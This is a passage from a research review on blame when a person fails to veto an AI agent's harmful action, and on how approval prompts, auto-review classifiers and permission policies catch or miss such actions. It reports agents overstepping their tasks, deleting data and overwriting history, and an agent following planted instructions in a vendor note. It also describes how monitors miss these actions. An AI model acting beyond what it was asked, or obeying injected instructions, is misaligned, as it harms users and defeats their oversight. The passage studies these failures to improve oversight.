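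Participants could assume that each decider had seen both options. Observers could have more sympathy for a manager who may have missed the notice, unless they think she should have been looking for it.

### Punishing people who did nothing

Ratings of blame cost nothing to give. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, made people pay to punish others. Their first study had 210 players in groups of five, who changed roles each round. In one version, a round went like this:

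1. One player can press a red button, which earns that player 40 units and costs a victim 120.
2. Two other players can each press a green button, which restores the victim's money. This costs 40 units, split between them if both press.
3. If nobody repairs the loss, the fifth player, a bystander, can propose fines of up to 30 units for the player who pressed red and for those who didn't press green.
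4. The fines take effect if the victim agrees. The bystander and the victim pay one unit for every three they take away.

When a round ended in harm, bystanders proposed fining only the player who had pressed red 15% of the time, only those who hadn't pressed green 5% of the time, both 35% of the time, and nobody the rest of the time. The pattern hardly changed in a second version, where fining the omission was cheaper because the harm required two players to press red and only one to refuse to press green.

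Actions also drew larger fines, by about 3 units on average. But of the 110 players who proposed at least one fine when they could fine both kinds of player, 86 fined someone at least once for doing nothing. When asked which was fairer to fine, 51% chose the action, 19% chose the omission and 30% saw no difference. The extra punishment for actions came mostly from people who thought it fairer to fine actions.

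The manager has less of an excuse than the players who didn't press green, because they were saving themselves money and she would only have had to click. On the other hand, the game always included someone who had actively caused the harm and could be fined for it, while nobody can fine an agent for sending the wrong file.

### Dividing blame between a person and an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the human and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't require blaming the other less. The average ratings of blame depended heavily on who chose the harmful method:

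| What happens in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a human to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells a human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 25 |

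Ratings of causation followed the same pattern. People considered the AI more of a cause when the user set only the goal, and the user more of a cause when the user also chose the method, even though the AI did the hacking.

The manager asked for a mailing and the agent picked the wrong file, which puts her in the second row. Approving the attachment could move her toward the first, because she would then have accepted the method as well as the goal. Knowingly letting the countdown finish might do the same, perhaps less strongly. Both are guesses, because no user in these stories reviewed the AI's plan. People may also blame an AI less for a careless mistake than for a bank robbery.

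People can blame the user less when someone else is involved. In another experiment by Carro and Lagnado, a developer had skipped safety tests, and the user gave the AI a harmless goal and then left it unsupervised. People judged this user less harshly than the one in the second row. The lack of supervision may still have counted against the user, but if so, the developer's negligence outweighed it.

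Blame also depends on how the AI is described. When the researchers described it as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had set only the goal fell from 50 to 28.

### The moral crumple zone

The evidence so far suggests that people will be fairly lenient with a manager who misses a veto. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives reasons to expect the opposite. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

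One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators made matters worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. News reports blamed human error. But the control room gave the operators misleading information about the water level, and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters.

A closer match for a missed veto is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while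 prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Police believed she had been streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame. Elish worries that blaming her makes it easy to overlook the people who designed the car and gave her a job that humans do badly.

Omission bias would predict leniency toward the safety driver because she only failed to act, but the crumple zone predicts harsh blame for that same failure. Acting in time was her whole job, so any harm that gets through looks like her fault. A "Stop" button can expose the manager to the same blame, because anyone can point out afterwards that she had 60 seconds to press it, however little the notice told her. In a similar medical example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a chatbot recommends the wrong drug and the nurse gets the blame for not catching it.

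Elish doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Overseers may therefore be safest from blame when they had no warning, and a notice that names the attachment is a warning even if nobody reads it.

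### Do people blame the supervisor more than the machine?

Elish's examples are well-known accidents, so they can't show how common the pattern is. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested this pattern with stories about cars with two drivers, one in control and one who monitors and can intervene. In one story, a machine drives toward a pedestrian and the human fails to take over, which is very similar to failing to veto an agent's action.

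In their second study, the human monitor scored about 70 out of 100 for blame, and the machine that was driving scored about 60. These scores combine ratings of blame and causation, and the machine's score also includes its manufacturer. A human who drove at the pedestrian while a machine failed to intervene scored 73, only slightly more than the human monitor. The first study also found more blame for humans than for machines. A third, in which the car had to hit either one person or five, found no reliable difference.

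The same study suggests that people still blamed a human monitor somewhat less for doing nothing. A monitor who wrongly took the wheel and swerved into a pedestrian received a blame rating of about 83, compared with 70 for one who failed to intervene. Part of that gap may exist because the machine had been driving correctly in the first case, so only the human was at fault.

Omission bias and the crumple zone can therefore both apply. People may blame the manager less for missing the chance to veto the email than for approving it, yet still blame her more than they blame the agent.

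People may also make little allowance for how hard it was to intervene. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people stories about a car that suddenly prompts its driver to take over, but the driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Participants rated the driver's responsibility more than 50 points out of 100 higher than that of the car or its manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but didn't blame that driver any less. Blame also didn't differ reliably between drivers who had chosen to use the car's entertainment system and those who had let their minds wander.

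In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers with only one option felt less responsible for a crash. Other people might not accept that excuse. A manager might feel that she had no real chance to stop the email, while her colleagues think she did.

When it is unclear who made a mistake, people also seem to blame a human more if their teammate was an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a bank employee and a teammate who processed loans together, and a harmful error that either could have made. Observers held the employee 9 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The researchers' analysis suggests that this was because people saw the AI as less free to decide for itself.

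That seems to conflict with the hacking stories, where people mostly blamed the AI when it chose the method. But in those stories, hacking was clearly the AI's idea. So if a log showed that the agent picked the file by itself, people might blame the manager less for the leak.

### Where the AI's share goes

A court can't make an AI pay damages, so someone else has to bear any blame that people put on it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who bears it, with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each juror read two stories, such as one about an AI that deletes a business's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first".

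The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the user's share to 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

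In 71 of the 97 cases where the AI had some fault (73%), the victim or the user ended up with a larger share of the fault. The user's share rose in 48 of them. Much of this increase was proportional, as with the second juror. The increase was more than proportional in only 26 of 95 cases (27%), and the user took on extra fault in 16 of those. People may therefore feel less sympathy for a manager whose agent made the mistake once they have to decide who pays.

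### Does silence count as consent?

American contract law usually doesn't treat silence as acceptance of an offer. Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of that law, lists the exceptions. Silence can count if someone takes the benefit of services they could have refused and had reason to know weren't free. It can also count if the person making the offer has indicated that silence is enough and the other person intends to accept, or if past dealings make it reasonable to expect the other person to say so if they don't accept. Using offered goods as one's own can also create a contract. These rules determine whether two parties have a contract, not who is to blame for a harm.

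The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers transactions the parties have agreed to conduct electronically. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Section 10 lets an individual escape the effect of her mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what she received, and not have benefited from it. This right doesn't cover mistakes by her own agent.

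In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked cookie box ticked on an online lottery's site wasn't valid consent, partly because the user might never have noticed the box. The same doubt arises when a user doesn't veto an agent's action, since they may not have read the notice. But the ruling concerns consent under EU privacy law, not responsibility for an agent's actions.

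Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The Article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand, but for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

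These duties don't apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). An agent that emails price lists wouldn't be high-risk merely because it acts by itself.

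## Do people examine the actions they approve?

Many people don't examine the actions they approve. In a 2026 experiment with an AI coding agent, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine requests. Testers who had already answered many requests did worse, which developers call approval fatigue. But most testers also missed the danger early on, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Some people approve out of habit, and others read the request but can't tell from it what the action will do.

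### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human reviewers with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

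The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few requests, but the experiment didn't test that.

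Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode blocked. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the group with 50 or more prompts may have included a larger share of people who click quickly, which would explain some of the fall from 17% to 5%.

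The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of a small stake. In the study, 1,236 online workers were asked to accept pop-ups signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some workers earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted any pop-up they should have refused. They made wrong choices 12 to 14 percentage points less often than workers with no bonus.

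With an improvement of that size, Anthropic's testers would have caught about a quarter of the dangerous commands. A developer who could lose a week's work has more at stake than 50 cents and might catch more. But the gap between the testers and auto mode was 75 points, and low motivation probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Habituation to warnings

Testers were already missing 83% of the dangerous commands when fatigue had hardly begun. They may have already formed the habit through years of clicking through similar boxes. Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus "habituation", and security researchers have studied it for well over a decade.

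Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain why people pay less attention to repeated warnings. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. The brain automatically compares each later warning with that model. If the two look alike, the brain responds less, and people rely on the model instead of studying the new warning. The model fades when they don't see the warning for a while, so attention partly recovers overnight.

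Habituation to warnings starts almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

Vance and colleagues also tested whether habituation changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps from a store that the researchers secretly ran. Each student first had to pass a quiz on four permissions to refuse, including permission to delete photos and to charge purchases to a credit card. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55%. It fell less when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

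These students knew what to refuse, and they saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average. A manager who approves a handful of emails a day could therefore become careless too, though probably more slowly than one who approves hundreds.

A 2013 experiment closely resembles Anthropic's. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer a rapid series of pop-ups and then changed the text. According to Vance and colleagues, only 14% noticed immediately. Busse and colleagues repeated a later version, in which the changed text told people to press "No" instead of "Yes". With ordinary pop-ups, 28% pressed "No" after one practice pop-up, 22% after three and 15% after 20. As with Anthropic's testers, most people missed the change from the start, and repetition made them more likely to miss it. The exact rates are less dependable, since 47% pressed "No" after one practice pop-up in the version that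 Busse and colleagues repeated.

People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may ignore similar warnings elsewhere, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023). This could explain the testers' poor start, but nobody measured their earlier habits.

### Does a 97% approval rate prove inattention?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. The company thinks this suggests that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

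The approval rate alone can't show whether people examine the actions they approve. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that examines every request it receives and decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its restricted workspace. The reviewing agent approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) in an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, but refused 90% in tests with invented cases of an agent overstepping its instructions.

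By that standard, users who reject 3% of requests are not especially lenient. But the two products send different actions for review, and people also reject safe commands, for example because they would rather do the job another way.

The comparison with plans is some evidence of inattention, but a plan is easier to question than a command. Users see a plan before the work starts, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. By the time the agent proposes a command, they may already have accepted the general approach. The 39% figure does show that users are willing to tell the agent no. The tester experiment is better evidence of inattention, because every tester saw one command that they should have refused.

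Many users also turn off prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

Some of this may be a deliberate change of method. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's steps. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. A user who works this way pays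 attention, but may notice a harmful action only after it has run.

### What software practitioners say

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

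Practitioners do look more closely at requests that seem risky. About 77% said they do this when an action would write or delete something or give the agent higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a harmful action looks routine, as when the manager expects an email with a price list attached and the approval box shows her one.

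Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. Software that learns from past clicks should therefore not treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking. Suppose the manager approves forty mailings without reading them because she is tired. If the agent then sends the forty-first without asking, it would be following a rule she never chose.

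The survey relied on volunteers, many of them from professional networks and online communities, who described their own behavior. People probably overstate how careful they are. Nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. The comparison is rough because these were different people doing different tasks, and someone can read a request carefully and still miss the problem.

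### When reading the request isn't enough

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information (a few reports fell into both groups). One such prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The analysis covered only reports of harm, so it can't show how often approval prevents harm.

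Most approval prompts in current products are a raw command on a single line, according to Wang and colleagues. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The reason not to send the price list is the supplier column inside the spreadsheet, and the manager could read every word in the approval box without learning that the column exists.

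Even people who check an agent's work can miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The study therefore distinguishes between how well people think they oversee an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether their checks can find a problem.

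A manager could fail in the same way if she opened the spreadsheet, checked that the prices were this month's, and clicked approve without scrolling to the last column. She would have made a real judgment about whether the prices were current, but not about the question that mattered.

### An automated classifier as the reviewer

Auto mode avoids fatigue by giving the job to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an earlier version worked:

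1. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, run without review.
2. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each remaining action and leans toward blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons through the case before deciding.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check cut this to 0.4%.

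That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Salerno and colleagues warn against the similar mistake of reading more into a person's approval than the person meant.

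*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation, which used tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear. Automated review missed some cases in which the agent overstepped, according to the summary of the results in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Its later experiment with testers suggests that few people do. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if such changes are rare enough for people to read each one properly. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*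 (2026) that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. Its August article covers sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

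This is weaker evidence than the tester experiment, because users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic had advised users to keep reviewing actions manually for high-stakes systems. If they followed that advice, manual sessions had more opportunities for serious damage, whoever was reviewing.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of a million manual sessions and 3,000 of a million auto mode sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would involve serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would then look safer among flagged sessions while causing slightly more harm overall. Without the flagging rates, we can't tell from this comparison which mode is safer.

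### What a reflexive click does to responsibility

People may favour active approval because it seems to keep a person responsible. That argument is weaker when people approve actions reflexively, although active approval still differs from a veto window in some ways.

Active approval holds the email while the manager is at lunch, but it protects nobody when she is at her desk and clicks without reading. If she catches harmful emails at the same rate as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, she will approve 86 out of every 100 harmful emails. Under a veto window, a manager who ignored the notices would let all 100 go out. Stopping 14 more is a small benefit for making every harmless email wait for a click.

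A user who approves an agent's action may also not feel very responsible for it, like the people in the ghost experiment who pressed a key without choosing the direction. Anthropic's testers would have been good people to ask about this, but the company reports only what they clicked.

Other people may still blame her, because the log records her click with her name and the time. Active approval could create a moral crumple zone in this way, since the log shows a decision even though she was on her sixtieth request of the day. If most people in her position would have clicked too, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how many requests she would get and what they would show her. She still bears some of it if reading them was her job, and she could have told the firm that she couldn't keep up.

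A firm that wants evidence of the approver's judgment needs more than a record of her click. It could log whether she opened the spreadsheet, or occasionally insert a harmless test email with an obvious mistake and see whether she stops it. The test would provide better evidence, since people can open a file and still miss what is wrong with it.

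## Which changes to approval requests help people catch harmful actions?

The most promising change is to show people what an action would do alongside what they asked for. In an experiment with 80 people, this cut the share of harmful requests they approved from 55% to between a quarter and a third. When people could write their own rules in advance, they received fewer requests but approved more actions that went beyond the task. Other changes made reviewing faster or more comfortable without clearly helping people catch more mistakes.

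### Showing what an action adds up to

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes requests that can look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

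Each participant used one of four versions of the approval request, with 20 people per version:

- **Description:** a short description of the action.
- **Details:** the exact tool, file and recipient as well.
- **Log:** the details, the user's original instruction, and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, rearranged. The user's instruction comes first, word for word. Just above the buttons, a statement gives the combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Links lead to the steps that support it. The ledger doesn't say whether the action breaks the instruction.

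Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Version | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding information accounted for 22.5 of the 30.8 points of improvement between the first version and the last. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but twenty people per version are too few to be sure. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also made each decision about five seconds faster with the ledger.

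People also refused more harmless requests as they saw more information, so some of the improvement could be general caution. But they did get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their d′, the standard measure of this ability in signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 with the description to 1.8 with the ledger.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless actions extra caution blocks for each harmful one it stops. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the description with the ledger would stop about 3 more harmful actions and block about 58 more harmless ones. People might also be less careful than they were in the experiment, where half the requests were harmful. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, blocked the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

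When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved as many harmful requests with the ledger as with the log (7 of 30 each). The experiment used only correct statements about combined effects, but a confident, wrong statement could lead people to approve something they would otherwise have checked. In a separate test without participants, the software meant to work out these effects missed 13 of 120 violations, and it did worse when some of the agent's activity went unrecorded.

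For the price list, a request of this kind might quote the manager's instruction to send customers the new prices and state that the attachment comes from the internal version, which lists supplier costs. She could then find the problem without opening the spreadsheet.

### Trying the action out first

Software can also run an action somewhere safe to determine what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files the agent can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. Someone who sees only the command can't tell which it will delete.

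The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container and gives a second AI model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking command called a harmful program, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper, compared with 35% to 94% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the program was harmless.

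The reviewer was a model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do as well with the same reports. Software also can't try out every action. Caper can roll back changes to files, but it can't recall a message that has left the machine, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. It reports the connections the program attempted and the files the program had read before attempting them. A similar report could warn the manager that the email would carry data from a file of supplier costs.

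### Rules written in advance

A person who sets rules beforehand should have fewer requests to answer and can decide without time pressure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

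One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automatic screening, in which a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, to the user. The third group wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Automatic screening | Own policy |
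|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions each person approved | 2.82 | 3.23 | 3.80 |
| Overreaching actions per person that ran without a request | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Share of overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The policy blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than automatic screening, though only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The policy also didn't reliably save time compared with requiring approval for every action.

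Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Every action that accessed private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". When asked, these participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

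Some of that gap arises because people who chose "never" for a category didn't get requests about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But the table's per-person averages include everyone, and policy users still approved about one more overreaching action each than people who approved everything. The experiment can't show why. People who had told the agent to ask may have relaxed because they took each question as a sign that their rules were working.

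Approving an overreaching action wasn't necessarily a mistake, because some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. In every group, at least 84% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. But policy users received 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of those requests. The day was also simulated, so nobody's own money or messages were at stake.

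People in all three groups reported feeling a high level of control, with no reliable difference between the policy and the other designs. Surveying them about how much control they felt would therefore have given little information about which design protected them.

Broad categories are part of the problem, because "spend money" covers both the airport ride that the user requested and the lounge pass that she didn't. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, the manager's agent is allowed to send emails and attach spreadsheets, and she asked for a mailing, but she didn't ask it to send customers the supplier costs.

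### Reusing an approval

An approval request can also let the person set a narrow rule for future actions. An "Always Allow" button for an email tool covers every future recipient and attachment. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, software that offers more limited choices, such as always allowing attachments from one folder to one recipient. After that, ConLeash requests approval only for actions the rule doesn't cover.

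Sixteen people tried both kinds of button, completing three tasks with each. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it was limited and 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. With ConLeash, earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it. These are gains in convenience, but the main results don't establish whether people refused more harmful actions. With 16 participants, the study could have detected only a large difference.

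In recordings of 50 real work sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 cases in which an agent exceeded an earlier approval. But detection only produces another request, which a person may approve without reading.

Reusing past approvals could make things worse in the price list example, because both versions of the list are in the same folder. If the manager had approved emailing files from that folder to customers last month, the agent might send the internal version this month without requesting approval. ConLeash would request approval again if it classified the internal file as more sensitive, but it relies on a language model for that classification.

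A firm rule such as "never send supplier costs to customers" would be safer if the software could apply it. ConLeash lets people write prohibitions in ordinary language, and it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 that participants wrote. The other three failed because they were worded too vaguely, as in "don't touch my photos".

### How often to ask

An agent that works through many steps could ask for approval after each one, only at the end, or at a few points in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model this choice as a way to save time. They watched eight people use agents. The participants commonly looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from there. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but with fewer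 checks there is more work to search and redo after a mistake.

A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose the person checks after every block of *L* steps. The agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake spoils all the later steps in the block. Confirming a result takes *c* seconds, inspecting one step takes *d*, and redoing one step takes *r*. If the agent always gets redone steps right, the expected time for checks and repairs in each block is:

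$$c + \sum_{m=1}^{L} p^{m-1}(1-p)\left[md + (L-m+1)r\right]$$

The term before the brackets is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*. The person then has to inspect *m* steps, and the agent has to redo everything from that step to the end of the block. The formula leaves out the time for explaining the correction because it is the same no matter when the person finds the mistake.

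Take a job with eight steps, where confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 20. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the person checks every step, each step costs 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 20) = 12.3 seconds, or about 98 seconds for the whole job. The other schedules work out as follows:

| When the person checks | Agent gets 90% of steps right | Agent gets 99% of steps right |
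|---|---|---|
| After every step | 98 seconds | 82 seconds |
| After every two steps | 67 seconds | 43 seconds |
| After every four steps | 61 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Only at the end | 74 seconds | 18 seconds |

Checking halfway and at the end is fastest with the less reliable agent, while a single check at the end is best with the more reliable one. The full model also accounts for mistakes in redone steps and differences in difficulty between steps, so it can place more checks where the agent is likely to fail.

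Zhou and colleagues tested the full model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checks at the recommended points reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred the extra checks. The time saved was about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

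This is good evidence about speed, but the model isn't designed to help people catch more harmful actions. It assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check, although the eight people in the first study missed a mistake in 5 of their 40 trials. It also treats every mistake as work that the agent can redo, but redoing the work doesn't recall an email that has already reached 200 customers.

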